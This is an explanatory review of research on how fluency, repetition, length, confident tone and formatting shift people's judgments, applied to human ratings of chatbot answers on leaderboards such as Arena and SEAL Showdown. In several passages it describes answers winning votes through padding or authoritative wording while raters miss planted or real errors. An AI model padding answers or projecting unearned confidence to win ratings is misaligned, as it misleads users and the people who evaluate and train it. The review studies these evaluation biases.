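Suppose, with invented numbers, that people have an 80% chance of knowing that a false statement is false and a 50% chance of calling it true when they guess. Suppose also that repeating the statement raises the chance that they call it true because it feels easy to process from 20% to 30%. If people use what they know first and rely on ease only when they don't know the answer, repetition raises their error rate from 12% to 13%. If they rely on ease first and use their knowledge only when ease doesn't settle the matter, repetition raises it from 28% to 37%. Fazio and colleagues found that the ease-first account fitted their data better.

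*Rethinking Knowledge's Impact on the Illusory Truth Effect* (2025) disputes this. It revised the knowledge-first account to reflect that recognising a true statement is easier than finding the fact that refutes a false one. The revised account and its rival fitted seven earlier data sets about equally well. In a new online experiment with 198 people, repetition had less effect on wildly implausible claims (0.17 standard deviations) than on plausible falsehoods (0.25) or true statements (0.37), and the knowledge-first account fitted much better.

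In their second experiment, students read a hint before judging some of the statements. For example, they read that helicopters need fuel and gliders don't before judging whether a helicopter is an airplane without an engine. The hints made students far better at telling true from false, but the effect of repetition didn't shrink. The knowledge-first account again fit the results better than its rival, but neither fit them well.

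Knowledge clearly improves people's verdicts, but researchers disagree about whether it also removes the influence of ease. A rater who remembers 29 February 2000 will probably reject the false bullet about leap years, however smoothly it reads. A rater who only half remembers a rule about years ending in 00 can be influenced more by ease.

### Long words and ugly fonts

If readers prefer text that is easy to read, they should judge writing with needlessly long words more harshly. In *Consequences of Erudite Vernacular Utilized Irrespective of Necessity*, Oppenheimer (2006) took excerpts from six application essays for graduate study in English and replaced either a third or all of the nouns, verbs and adjectives with their longest synonyms in a thesaurus. Students decided whether to admit each writer and rated how sure they were, and he combined the two answers into a score from −7 to 7.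 The originals averaged 0.67, the versions with a third of those words replaced averaged −0.17, and the versions with all of them replaced averaged −2.1.

Swapping words by rule can produce bad prose, so the students may have given lower ratings because of misused words. Oppenheimer therefore did the reverse, replacing long words in a sociology dissertation abstract with shorter ones. Readers rated the simplified version's author as more intelligent (4.80 against 4.26 out of 7). In another experiment, students rated Descartes as more intelligent when they read the simpler of two translations of a passage he wrote, whether or not they knew it was his.

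The three results point in the same direction, but each is statistically weak. Recalculating the main comparisons from the reported test statistics with the usual two-sided test gives p-values of about .09 for the essays, .06 for Descartes and .05 for the dissertation. The results support the modest claim that needlessly difficult wording doesn't make a writer seem cleverer, and probably makes the writer seem less clever. A chatbot that explains tax law in plain sentences may therefore seem more expert than one that uses needlessly complicated ones.

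Another idea from this research is that people think more carefully when text is hard to read. Alter and colleagues (2007) gave 40 Princeton students three maths problems, each with a tempting wrong answer. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. Most people's first thought is that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Students who read the problems in a hard-to-read font solved 2.45 of the three on average, compared with 1.90 for those given a normal font. If this effect were general, fluent AI answers would be doubly risky, because they would seem truer and readers would also scrutinise them less.

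Meyer, Frederick and colleagues (2015), in *Disfluent Fonts Don't Help People Solve Math Problems*, combined that experiment with 16 attempts to repeat it, for a total of 7,367 participants. People solved an average of 1.43 problems in the normal font and 1.42 in the difficult one. They traced the original result to a single problem, which only 4 of the 20 students with the normal font had solved. Half of a larger sample of Princeton students solved it, so the comparison group in the first experiment was probably unusually weak. People took slightly longer with the difficult font (53 seconds instead of 50) but didn't reason any better. Sirota, Theodoropoulou and Juanchich (2020), in *Disfluent fonts do not help people to solve math and non-math problems*, later reached the same conclusion with other kinds of problem.

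Alter and colleagues also reported that hard-to-read lettering made people rely less on peripheral cues when judging a persuasive message. The pooled experiments didn't test this claim, which is closer to what raters do. But the best-known evidence that difficulty triggers careful thought has failed to replicate, so there is little reason to assume that raters will examine an answer more closely because it is awkward to read.

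### Length

The simplest explanation for the appeal of long answers, which are usually more work to read than short ones, is that people follow a rule of thumb that more support means a stronger case. The rule is sensible when each reason is separate from the others. Three witnesses who saw the same car are better evidence than one witness who tells the story three times. In Petty and Cacioppo's experiment on the number of arguments, students with little at stake behaved as if they were counting reasons without considering what each one added.

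Length can also suggest effort. In *The Effort Heuristic*, Kruger, Wirtz and colleagues (2004) found that people rated a poem, a painting and a suit of armour more highly when they thought the work had taken longer to make. Perceived effort affected ratings more when quality was hard to judge. Ziano and colleagues (2023) got mixed results when they repeated the first two experiments, so the size of this effect is uncertain. Inferring effort from length still makes sense for human writers, since careless people seldom write much more than they need to.

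Readers may also take length as a sign of knowledge, since someone who knows little about calendars soon runs out of things to say. Both this inference and the one about effort depend on long text being hard to produce, but a language model produces it easily. It can write the extra 350 words in seconds and keep adding plausible sentences after it has run out of facts. Raters used to reading human writing may still make the same inferences about a model's answers.

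Length even counts against an answer in one respect, because each extra claim could be wrong. If a writer has a 2% chance of getting any claim wrong, an answer with three claims has a 6% chance of containing at least one error, and an answer with twelve has a 22% chance. A rater who wants an answer free of mistakes should therefore be a little more suspicious of the longer one, contrary to the rule of thumb.

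### Confidence

Speakers generally have some idea of how sure they are, but listeners can only infer it from what they say. Someone who has just looked up a train time says "it leaves at 6:15", while someone who half remembers it says "around six, I think". If people mostly speak this way, it makes sense to trust the firmer statement, especially since a person who is confidently wrong risks embarrassment later.

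Readers do notice hedges. In the studies that Ye and colleagues pooled, people rated statements as less true than new ones if they had first seen them with a phrase such as "it is unlikely that". Repetition usually makes statements seem more true. This reversal is based on only seven estimates.

Confidence can also make people trust a speaker less. In *Calibration Trumps Confidence as a Basis for Witness Credibility*, Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues (2007) asked people to judge witnesses in legal cases. An error damaged a witness's credibility more if the witness had been confident about it, and after an error the less confident witness could seem more believable. People were responding to calibration, which is how well someone's confidence matches how often they are right.

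A calculation with invented numbers shows why this is reasonable. Suppose a listener thinks there is an 80% chance that a speaker is careful and a 20% chance that he is a bluffer. Careful speakers are right 95% of the time when they sound certain, and bluffers only 60% of the time. The listener should expect a confident claim to be right 88% of the time. If she catches the speaker in one confident error, the chance that he is careful drops to 33%, and she should expect his confident claims to be right only 72% of the time. If he had hedged instead, and both types were equally unreliable when they hedged, the chance that he is careful would have stayed at 80% after the error.

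This correction works only if the listener finds the error and knows who made it. Cross-examination can expose a witness's errors, but an Arena voter judges anonymous answers, and nobody tells her later which ones were wrong. A paid rater may never learn which answers contained mistakes either. Raters therefore have the same reason as other listeners to trust a firm tone, but they lack the usual chance to withdraw that trust. The tone also need not reflect the answer's reliability, since Hosking and colleagues could change it with an instruction.

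### What is a cue worth?

Using cues can still be reasonable. A cue's usefulness depends on its cue validity, meaning how often it points to the better answer. Suppose the longer answer is better in 60 out of 100 pairs. A rater who always picks the longer one needs perhaps two seconds per pair and gets 60 right in a little over three minutes. Suppose another rater checks the claims, gets 85 right and takes four minutes per pair, the middle of the range that Chiang and colleagues measured. She needs six hours and forty minutes, so each of her 25 extra correct verdicts takes about 16 more minutes.

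Now suppose writers notice that longer answers win. In some of the 60 pairs where the better answer was longer, the writer of the weaker answer pads it until it is the longer of the two. The padding adds nothing of value, so the other answer is still better.

| Pairs in which padding makes the weaker answer longer | Right when choosing by length | Right when checking |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 85% |
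| 10 | 50% | 85% |
| 30 | 30% | 85% |

All the figures in the table are invented, and the last column is too optimistic, because padding gives a checker more to read and more places to miss an error. After ten padded answers, choosing the longer answer is no better than tossing a coin. After thirty, it is much worse, and the rater would do better to always choose the shorter one.

A rater could in principle learn to do that. Silva and colleagues reversed the usual effect by training people to associate ease with falsehood. The reversal was easier to produce when the ease came from readable colours than when it came from repetition. But people can learn that a cue has stopped working only by finding out which answers were right, so a rater who never sees a gold label cannot tell the first row of the table from the third.

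Writers try to exploit the cues readers use to judge writing. Oppenheimer cites evidence that students who use more long words tend to have higher test scores and exam grades, so long words are a valid cue to ability. Of the 110 Stanford students he surveyed, 86% admitted to complicating their language to make an essay sound more valid or intelligent. This seems to fail because long words also make the essay harder to read. Padding an AI answer with clear, easy sentences doesn't have this drawback.

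Collecting more votes doesn't solve the problem either. If three raters check independently and each is right 85% of the time, their majority is right about 94% of the time, because they seldom make the same mistake. Three raters who all choose by length make the same mistakes, so their majority is right 60% of the time, the same as one of them alone.

Whether checking is worthwhile depends on who pays for it and who benefits. At a wage of $15 an hour, four minutes of checking cost $1. Checking raises the chance of a correct verdict by 25 percentage points, so it is worth doing if a correct verdict is worth more than $4. It could easily be worth that to a developer whose model will answer millions of questions. A rater who earns the same for either verdict gains nothing from the extra four minutes, and can reasonably go by length even when a model gets better ratings from her just by writing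 longer answers.

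## How much do length and formatting move people's preferences?

Scale AI, which sells training data to AI developers, runs a leaderboard called SEAL Showdown, based on votes by users of its chat application. Users sometimes get two answers instead of one in the middle of a conversation, and can prefer either, call both good or call both bad. According to Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025), an answer 2,000 tokens longer than the other won 67% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens shorter won 20%. Tokens are the words and word fragments that a language model reads and writes, and 2,000 of them make about 1,500 English words. If ties account for the remaining 13%, the longer answer won about 77% of the votes that had a winner.

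That is a big effect, but 1,500 words is also a big difference, and these are raw win rates. Google's Gemini models wrote the longest answers on Showdown, and Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first before any adjustment. It may have won because its answers were long, or because they were both good and long. To measure the effect of length, researchers have to control for which model wrote each answer.

### How style control works

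LMSYS, the research group that started Chatbot Arena, published an analysis of this kind in 2024, titled *Does style matter?* It adds style to the Bradley-Terry formula, which otherwise explains each vote using only the two models' scores.

1. For each vote, record the two models and the winner. Fitting Bradley-Terry scores to these records is a logistic regression, a standard method for estimating how various factors change the probability of a yes-or-no outcome.
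2. Count four features of each answer: its length in tokens and its numbers of headings, lists and bold passages. LMSYS counts the last three from the Markdown, the simple codes that chatbots use for formatting.
3. For each feature, divide the difference between the two answers by their total. For length this is (length A − length B) / (length A + length B). Answers of 500 and 520 tokens differ by only 0.02 on this measure, while answers of 20 and 40 tokens differ by 0.33, although the gap is 20 tokens both times. The two leap-year answers, at 400 and 50 words, differ by 0.78.
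4. Fit the regression again with a coefficient for each feature as well as a score for each model.

The formula becomes

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(sA − sB + g1z1 + g2z2 + g3z3 + g4z4)))

where each z is the difference in one feature and each g is that feature's coefficient. If the answers match in all four features, every z is zero and only the models' scores count.

The regression can separate the effect of a model's skill from that of its answer length only because the same model sometimes writes long answers and sometimes short ones. If a model always wrote exactly twice as much as its opponent, no amount of data would show whether people voted for it because of its skill or its length.

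*Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (Chen, Chiang and colleagues, April 2025) repeated the analysis with emojis and tone added. The coefficients for length and formatting barely changed.

| Feature | 2024, all four | 2024, length only | 2024, formatting only | 2025, with tone and emojis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | 0.267 | – | 0.238 |
| Lists | 0.031 | – | 0.111 | 0.020 |
| Headings | 0.024 | – | 0.044 | 0.029 |
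| Bold | 0.019 | – | 0.056 | 0.014 |

LMSYS calls length the dominant style factor. Lists seem to matter a good deal when the regression leaves out length, but their coefficient falls from 0.111 to 0.031 when length is included. Answers with lists presumably tend to be longer, so most of the apparent preference for lists is a preference for longer answers.

The effect of 0.249 on a single vote depends on what LMSYS means when it writes that it "normalizes" each difference after the third step. It doesn't define the word, which usually means dividing by the standard deviation, so that a value of 1 stands for a difference of ordinary size. If LMSYS did this, an answer that is one standard deviation longer would have a 56% chance of winning an otherwise even contest, and one that is two standard deviations longer would have a 62% chance. One standard deviation of extra headings would give a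 50.6% chance.

If LMSYS instead left the difference on its original scale, where it can't exceed 1, length could raise an answer's share of otherwise even votes to at most 56%. The long leap-year answer would win 55%. With standardised differences, it would win about 66% if the standard deviation were 0.3 (an invented figure). The coefficients are therefore stronger evidence for the order of the four features than for the size of their effects.

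Even 56% matters on a leaderboard, because the top models have similar scores. Arena-style rankings often use the Elo scale from chess, on which a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning. A coefficient of 0.249 is worth about 43 points. The 13 models on Showdown's September 2025 leaderboard spanned only 120 points, and adding 43 points to the seventh-highest score would have moved it to second place.

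### Which models rose and fell

Style control changed the order of the 2024 leaderboard noticeably. These are some of the models' overall ranks before and after.

| Model | No control | Length only | Formatting only | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |

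GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini, the small models from OpenAI and xAI, fell in the rankings. Their earlier positions had puzzled people who found them weaker in use. Anthropic's Claude models rose. On the harder prompts, Claude 3 Opus went from 14th to 7th and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from second to a tie for first. LMSYS also lists Meta's Llama 3.1 405B among the models that rose substantially, but it stayed sixth overall and only moved from fourth to third on hard prompts.

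Some of these changes look larger in rank than in points, because several models shared sixth place and a small loss of points can drop a model several places. The formatting-only column also overcorrects for lists and headings. Its regression leaves out length, so it attributes some of length's effect to them. That probably explains why Claude 3 Opus did better with only formatting controlled than with all four features controlled.

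For the 2025 extension, Chen and colleagues had a language model sort each answer's tone into five categories, from very negative to very positive. A very positive tone had a coefficient of 0.029, about the same as headings, while neutral and negative tones had coefficients of −0.026 and −0.043. Emojis made almost no difference (−0.004). With these controls, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell, and Claude 3.7 rose.

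Tone appears to matter more in the raw results, where very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. These percentages don't adjust for length or for the models involved, so positive answers may have won partly because the more cheerful models were also better or wordier. Very negative answers also beat neutral ones, 54% of the time. Chen and colleagues suggest that some users had asked the chatbot to make fun of them. If so, the harsh tone was part of the content they requested.

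### Do other votes show the same thing?

Showdown's voters, like Arena's, favour length and formatting. When Scale AI controlled for length, Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from first to fourth and Gemini 2.5 Flash from fifth to tenth. OpenAI's o3 rose from ninth to fifth when Scale controlled only for formatting. Scale had shown voters o3's raw output, which often lacked Markdown, so the model may have lost votes because of how its answers were displayed. With all the controls applied, o3 was ninth again.

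The two sites' effect sizes aren't comparable because Scale uses the plain difference in tokens. It treats a 100-token answer against a 2,100-token one the same as 4,000 against 6,000, while Arena's measure gives 0.91 for the first pair and 0.20 for the second. Scale doesn't share the votes behind its rankings, so outsiders can't refit them with Arena's formula. Scale's voters are also a particular group. About 89% have or are studying for a degree, roughly 60% had voted three times or fewer, and most asked conversational questions.

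Scale also controlled for loading time, since the two answers appear as the models write them. Voters preferred the slower answer. Scale guesses that they took the wait as a sign of deeper thought, just as people in the effort experiments valued a painting more if they believed it had taken longer to make. Slower models may also give more careful answers, and Scale concedes that unmeasured differences like this could explain the style effects it found.

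In *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs*, the economist Caoui (2025) reached nearly the opposite conclusion about waiting. Arena votes from 2024 and 2025 showed that voters liked reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, less than the models' benchmark scores would predict. Caoui attributes this to a dislike of slow answers. Researchers in both studies inferred the motive from votes and did not ask voters about the wait.

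The model in Caoui's preliminary draft lets voters' tastes vary with the prompt. Bold text, tables and lists helped most when people wanted information or practical guidance. Complex language helped in mathematics and coding but hurt in most requests for practical guidance. Voters also strongly disliked tentative answers. An average coefficient hides the differences between prompts. For example, style control with a single coefficient for headings gives a heading the same estimated appeal in a travel plan as in a condolence letter.

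A blog post by Liu (2026) examines votes between models that are about equally good. Liu used about 98,000 votes from a dataset that Arena released and fitted a regression to predict the winners from 11 features of the text, such as word count, bold passages and hedging, without using the meaning of the answers. Given one random win and one random loss, the regression ranked the win higher 65.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Word count was the best predictor, and flattery had no detectable effect.

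In contests between models whose overall win rates were within five percentage points of each other, the figure was 58.5%, and the coefficient for word count fell by 76%. Much of the apparent effect of length thus seems to come from stronger models writing more, which is why Arena's regression includes model scores. Paragraphs and bullet points mattered relatively more in these contests.

Liu's prediction is only 8.5 points better than guessing, which is too little to support the conclusion that formatting decides the winner between evenly matched models. Models that are equal on average can also differ on a given prompt, and the one that understood the question may also be the one that organised its answer well. The goodness-of-fit score of 0.044 doesn't measure a share of variation, so it doesn't show, as Liu claims, that style leaves 96% of the variation in preferences unexplained. Some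 of what style does leave unexplained must come from differences in taste and careless clicks rather than quality.

Arena now appears to use style control by default on its main text leaderboard. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, Arena made the ordinary Bradley-Terry formula the default for its search leaderboard in August 2025, because style affected votes differently there. This exception implies that style control was already the default elsewhere, although the log begins in July 2025 and doesn't record the switch. Arena's *FAQ* confirms that the site still uses style control.

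In May 2026 Arena extended the same technique to two other influences on votes, adding a feature to the regression for each. It had begun inserting comparisons into ordinary chats with a single model, where voters favoured the answer on the left and models from the company whose model they had just been using. These corrections are easier to defend than the one for length, since being on the left can't make an answer better.

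### Is the preference for length a bias?

Longer answers are often better, and Arena's regression only partly adjusts for this. It gives each model its own score, which accounts for better models writing longer answers, but it doesn't account for a model's longer answers being better than its shorter ones.

The length coefficient is neither an upper nor a lower limit on length bias. If the longer answer happens to be better in 56% of otherwise even pairs, voters who ignore length and always choose the better content will still produce a coefficient of about 0.25 for that difference in length. If models ramble when they don't know the answer, the longer answer will often be worse, and voters who are drawn to length may cancel this out, leaving a coefficient near zero despite their bias. LMSYS acknowledges that its analysis is observational and that what counts as a confounder, a factor to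 remove, is partly a matter of interpretation.

Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, try to separate the legitimate part of length's effect on preferences from the rest. They propose that a judge's view of an answer's quality is the sum of its desirability and its information mass. Desirability covers whether the answer is correct, consistent and inoffensive, and doesn't depend on length. Information mass is how much information the answer gives the reader, which normally grows with length. They estimate it with conditional entropy, a measure of how much information a text contains given the question. On this account, people and machines prefer long answers mainly because they contain more information.

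The experiments behind the split used GPT-4 as the judge. Hu and colleagues had it answer 805 prompts under various instructions, then compare the results with its own ordinary answers. The same answer pasted three times in a row, which added length but no information, won less than half the time. Answers full of broad, unrelated detail also lost. Detailed answers beat ordinary ones, which beat concise ones. Length alone evidently isn't enough to win GPT-4's preference. These experiments don't show whether people would react the same way, and text pasted three times is much easier to notice than the polite padding in a typical chatbot's answer.

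For a smaller part of the study, Hu and colleagues recruited 25 researchers and professionals from the technology industry, and five of them judged each pair of answers. They compared the answers GPT-4 wrote under each instruction first with its ordinary answers, which averaged 364 words, and then with answers from the same range of lengths. The percentages show how often the human judges preferred the answer written under each instruction.

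| Instruction to GPT-4 | Against ordinary answers | Against answers of similar length |
|---|---|---|
| Be concise | 10.8% | 29.6% |
| Be detailed | 61.6% | 56.0% |
| Be detailed, relevant and logical | 66.7% | 58.9% |

Experts in language models evidently dislike short answers too. GPT-4 preferred the concise answers 16% of the time, and the experts chose them even less often. When the competing answers were of similar length, the detailed answers' lead over an even split fell from nearly 12 points to 6. Something that comes with length therefore accounted for about half of the lead, though not necessarily length itself. GPT-4 presumably used the extra words in the competing answers to say more, so matching two answers for length largely matches them for information too.

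The concise answers still lost most of the time to answers of similar length, perhaps because the instruction to give only the crucial points had removed things the judges wanted. The length ranges were also 200 words wide, so a "similar" answer could be much longer. When Hu and colleagues repeated the comparison with concise answers from two other models, matching the lengths hardly changed the scores. Llama 3 70B's went from 5.7% to 7.2%, and Qwen 1.5 72B's from 9.2% to 8.6%.

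Hu and colleagues also looked at 14 public collections of preference data and found that the preferred answer was generally the longer one. They present this as a human tendency, but some of the preferences didn't come from people. GPT-4 wrote the preferred answers in one collection, and a reward model judged the answers in another.

If people value information rather than length itself, they should stop preferring longer answers at some point. GPT-4 did in Hu and colleagues' data. Its own answers won more often as they grew from about 150 words (21%) to about 700 (71%), but answers of about 900 words won only 67%. There is less evidence from people. Hu and colleagues describe one question, whether a tweet was offensive, on which GPT-4 preferred a very long answer and people preferred a shorter one. On Showdown, the longer answer still won comfortably when the gap was 2,000 tokens, but that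 average covers every kind of prompt and could hide many on which people preferred the shorter answer. Arena's regression can't show a turning point either, because it has a single coefficient for length and so can't capture an effect that changes direction as answers get longer.

How to treat people's preference for a style depends partly on what their votes are used for. Scale wants to rank "core model capabilities", so it removes the effect of style from the scores. Caoui treats votes as evidence of what customers want and counts a better-liked style as a benefit to them. By Caoui's estimate, improvements in the models' intelligence account for 61% of what the average user gained from better chatbots between July 2024 and July 2025, and for 71% in coding. Tone, readability and formatting account for nearly half of the gain in practical guidance. A leaderboard with style control would leave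 out much of the improvement in tone, readability and formatting.

These positions are compatible as long as the answers have the qualities voters choose them for. But a vote for the long leap-year answer looks the same whether the voter wanted the history or took length as a sign of accuracy, so a leaderboard can't correct one kind of vote without also correcting the other.

A randomised experiment could tell them apart. Researchers would add empty padding to a copy of an answer and see which version people choose. If the padded version won more than half of the votes, that would be length bias in the strict sense. LMSYS announced in 2024 that it hoped to run randomised trials of length and formatting. Even if a formatting trial kept the words constant, people could still disagree about whether a preference for formatting is a bias, because a numbered list can make the same recipe easier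 to follow.

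## Do raters miss errors in answers that read well?

Accepting a false statement as true is a mistake, while preferring a longer answer may be reasonable. To find out whether a surface cue causes such mistakes, researchers need to know which answers contain errors and change the cue without changing the errors. Few studies do both. Several only compare answers as the models wrote them, where a confident tone or a long explanation may coincide with other differences.

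Most of these studies used models from 2022 to 2024, whose error rates are now out of date, but the studies still show how people read an answer that contains an error. One small experiment from 2026 used answers from OpenAI's GPT-5.

### Which errors lower a rating?

Hosking and colleagues began by estimating how much each kind of error lowers an overall rating. They collected 900 texts, consisting of news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. Four language models had written most of them, and the rest came from the original datasets. One group of crowdworkers gave the overall scores, and another looked for ten faults:

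- harmful or offensive content
- bad grammar or spelling
- acting like a person, or offering to do something a chatbot can't do
- repetition
- refusing a reasonable request
- ignoring the requested format or length
- going off topic
- factual errors
- misrepresenting information in the request, which the researchers call inconsistency
- self-contradiction

A regression then estimated how far the overall score fell when each fault was present. Refusals lowered it most, far more than factual errors or inconsistency did. Four faults had no measurable effect, but they were the rarest, so we can't tell from this data how much people mind them.

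The small penalty for factual errors could mean that raters noticed the errors and didn't mind them much, or that they didn't notice them. The regression can't separate these explanations, partly because other crowdworkers supplied the list of errors. Those crowdworkers agreed with one another at 0.94 about refusals but only at 0.64 about factual errors, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. If they marked some correct statements as errors and missed some real errors, the estimated penalty will be too small, even if raters punished every error they saw.

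The crowdworkers' general impression of a text also affected how they judged its facts. Hosking and colleagues mixed in some texts that a model had written for a different prompt. These texts were off topic but no less accurate. Crowdworkers marked them as factually wrong and self-contradictory more often, even though the instructions told them to judge facts regardless of the request and to check them on Wikipedia or Google.

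In *Dissecting Human and LLM Preferences*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024) used about 5,200 Arena votes to study the same question. They had OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo compare each pair of answers on 29 properties, including the number of minor, moderate and severe errors. They then estimated how often an answer would win if it were better on one property and equal on the rest.

| The answer has fewer | People prefer it | GPT-4-Turbo prefers it |
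|---|---|---|
| Minor errors | 49% | 50% |
| Moderate errors | 52% | 58% |
| Severe errors | 63% | 76% |

Unsurprisingly, a minor error doesn't decide a vote, since the severity labels reflect how much an error damages the answer. The figure for moderate errors is more worrying. People also disliked answers that stated the model's limits, and favoured answers that supported an opinion they had given in the prompt.

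The comparison with GPT-4-Turbo is unfair to people because GPT-4-Turbo also labelled the errors, so as a judge it was likely to mark answers down for the same faults. Four of the authors checked a sample of the error labels and agreed with 85%, so a well-informed voter would sometimes have been right to ignore a labelled error. The results are also only correlations, because nobody added or removed an error to see whether the vote changed.

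### Confident wording

In their second experiment, Hosking and colleagues gave a model hidden instructions to vary the style of its texts. Besides the authoritative and cautious versions, it wrote one set in simple words, as if for a child, one in complex technical language, and one with no style instruction. Separate raters confirmed that the instructions had worked, though they also found the simple texts less assertive.

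An instruction could change how many errors a model makes, so the researchers checked about 300 of the 1,500 texts themselves. The table shows the percentage of texts, excluding refusals, in which each group found an error.

| Instruction | Factual errors: crowdworkers | Factual errors: authors | Inconsistency: crowdworkers | Inconsistency: authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3 | 20.3 | 5.0 | 15.2 |
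| Authoritative | 2.2 | 24.6 | 2.6 | 19.3 |
| Cautious | 7.1 | 12.5 | 8.5 | 14.6 |
| Simple | 5.1 | 25.0 | 4.1 | 16.7 |
| Complex | 4.4 | 18.6 | 2.4 | 10.2 |

Crowdworkers found factual errors less than a tenth as often as the researchers did in authoritative-sounding texts, but more than half as often in cautious ones. They may have caught even fewer real errors than these rates suggest, since they could have marked some true statements as errors. They also judged the authoritative-sounding texts to be more accurate, while the researchers found the cautious ones more accurate.

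Complex language didn't hide factual errors in the same way. Crowdworkers reported about as many factual errors in complex texts as in simple ones. But they overlooked repetition in complex texts, marking it in 3.2% of them, while the authors marked it in 15.2%.

This is the most direct evidence that a confident tone makes people miss errors, but the numbers are small. The reported percentages fit 14 errors in 57 authoritative texts and 6 in 48 cautious ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The authors also knew what they were testing, and they acknowledge that their own labels are not strictly unbiased.

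Besides changing the tone, the cautious instruction raised refusals from 3.5% to 24%. The remaining texts tended to be shorter, with fewer claims that could be wrong, and a single doubtful claim is easier to spot in a short text. The experiment therefore shows the effect of telling a model to sound sure or unsure, not the effect of tone alone.

Individual crowdworkers also probably noticed more errors than the table suggests, because of how the researchers combined their marks. In the first experiment, a text counted as containing an error only if most of the people who checked it said so, and a tie counted as half. The second experiment had a similar design. Under this rule, if four people each have a one-in-five chance of spotting an error, their combined marks would catch only about one error in ten.

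They also had little time to check both texts in a pair for several kinds of error. They earned 60 pence per pair, and their median pay was over £13 an hour, which works out to less than three minutes per pair. The graduate students who fact-checked Arena answers took three to five minutes per pair.

Hosking and colleagues also report that a text's overall quality rating had a correlation of 0.68 with how assertive the text seemed and 0.53 with its complexity, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. These correlations compare different texts, so they don't show that assertiveness raised the ratings. A text that answers the question directly may seem both good and assertive. A refusal is unassertive and unhelpful, so any refusals among the texts would strengthen the correlation between assertiveness and quality.

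The hidden instructions are better evidence on this point. Telling a model to write as an authority raised the quality ratings slightly, while telling it to be cautious gave the lowest ratings. Part of the correlation may therefore come from a dislike of hesitant answers. The same dislike appeared in the Arena votes analysed by Caoui and by Li and colleagues. One of the five models, Command 52B, sounded less assertive than others but was rated as highly.

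### Planted errors, short answers and bad grammar

In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) planted errors in answers rather than looking for ones that models had made by accident. They had GPT-4 answer 40 general questions in 12 ways and edited the results by hand where it had not followed the instructions. Some answers were correct, and others contained one minor factual error, about three minor ones or about three major ones. Two more versions were factually correct but imitated learners of English, one with spelling mistakes and the other with grammar mistakes. Each version was written at about 100 words and at about 50.

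The major errors were obvious. For example, the flawed answer to a question about coping with stress recommended ten cups of coffee a day, at least five hours of television and "Floga", a mixture of flute-playing and yoga.

Wu and Aji had 377 crowdworkers and 20 people they call experts compare the answers in pairs. The experts had a master's degree or higher from an English-speaking country and made only 200 of the 5,280 comparisons. Wu and Aji turned the results into Elo ratings. The next table shows how many points lower answers with each flaw scored than the correct 100-word answer.

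| Flaw | Crowdworkers | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| One minor factual error | 17 | 25 |
| Several minor factual errors | 59 | 138 |
| Several major factual errors | 66 | 270 |
| Spelling mistakes | 50 | 24 |
| Grammar mistakes | 76 | 54 |
| Half the length | 121 | 133 |

A correct answer lost nearly twice as many points with crowdworkers when its length was halved as when several major errors were added. Their ratings imply that a 100-word answer with major errors would beat a correct 50-word answer about 58% of the time, counting a tie as half a win. The experts' ratings imply 31%.

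Wu and Aji also conclude that factual errors harm a rating less than bad grammar does. But among the crowdworkers, major factual errors and grammar mistakes differed by only 10 points, which is close to a tie. The experts penalised major errors far more than grammar (270 points against 54). There were few expert comparisons, so the smaller differences in their ratings could be due to chance, but this gap is large.

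Careless clicking can't fully explain the crowdworkers' results. If many of them had chosen at random, every flaw would have lowered their scores less than it lowered the experts'. But crowdworkers penalised short answers almost as much as the experts did, and major errors only a quarter as much. So they must have been paying attention, but more often to how much an answer contained than to whether it was true.

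The researchers controlled the errors, the language mistakes and the length, so the differences between versions are better evidence of cause than a correlation. Marking down short answers may be reasonable rather than biased, since 50 words on coping with stress may leave out useful advice, but preferring a longer answer whose advice is wrong is harder to defend.

When Wu and Aji asked crowdworkers to rate accuracy, helpfulness and language separately, the crowdworkers still barely distinguished short correct answers from short answers with major errors, rating the accuracy of the correct ones at 963 and the flawed ones at 955. This weakens the idea that raters see the errors but let other qualities outweigh them. At least with short answers, most of these crowdworkers seem not to have recognised the errors.

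Raters might also be impressed by a model that imitates the style of a better one. Wu and Aji cite *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande and colleagues, 2023) as evidence of a gap between how users perceive models and how the models do on standard tests. Li and colleagues cite it as evidence that writing style influences preferences. Comparing models can reveal such a gap, but models differ in more than style, so these comparisons are weaker evidence about its cause than experiments that plant errors in otherwise similar answers.

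### When people can test the answer

Programmers should be harder to fool because they can run code to see whether it works. In *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2023) compared ChatGPT's answers to 517 questions from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions, with the human answers that the askers had accepted. They used the free version of ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5. They found that 52% of ChatGPT's answers contained incorrect information and 77% were wordier than necessary.

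Twelve programmers then compared 56 pairs of answers, each with one by ChatGPT and one by a person. They missed incorrect answers 39% of the time. All of them tested code from at least one answer, and seven looked up unfamiliar terms. They did worst when an error was hard to verify, such as when finding it required running the code in a full programming environment or reading long documentation.

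The programmers still preferred the human answer 65% of the time, and they rated human answers as more correct, giving them an average of 4.4 out of 5 compared with 3.2 for ChatGPT's. They also correctly identified the ChatGPT answer about 81% of the time, so some may have judged it partly by ChatGPT's reputation.

Kabir and colleagues stress that 77% of the ChatGPT answers people preferred were wrong, but this may represent only 17 answers out of 22, and the percentage depends on how many of the study's ChatGPT answers were wrong overall. If three-quarters of them had been wrong, people who ignored accuracy when choosing would have produced much the same figure.

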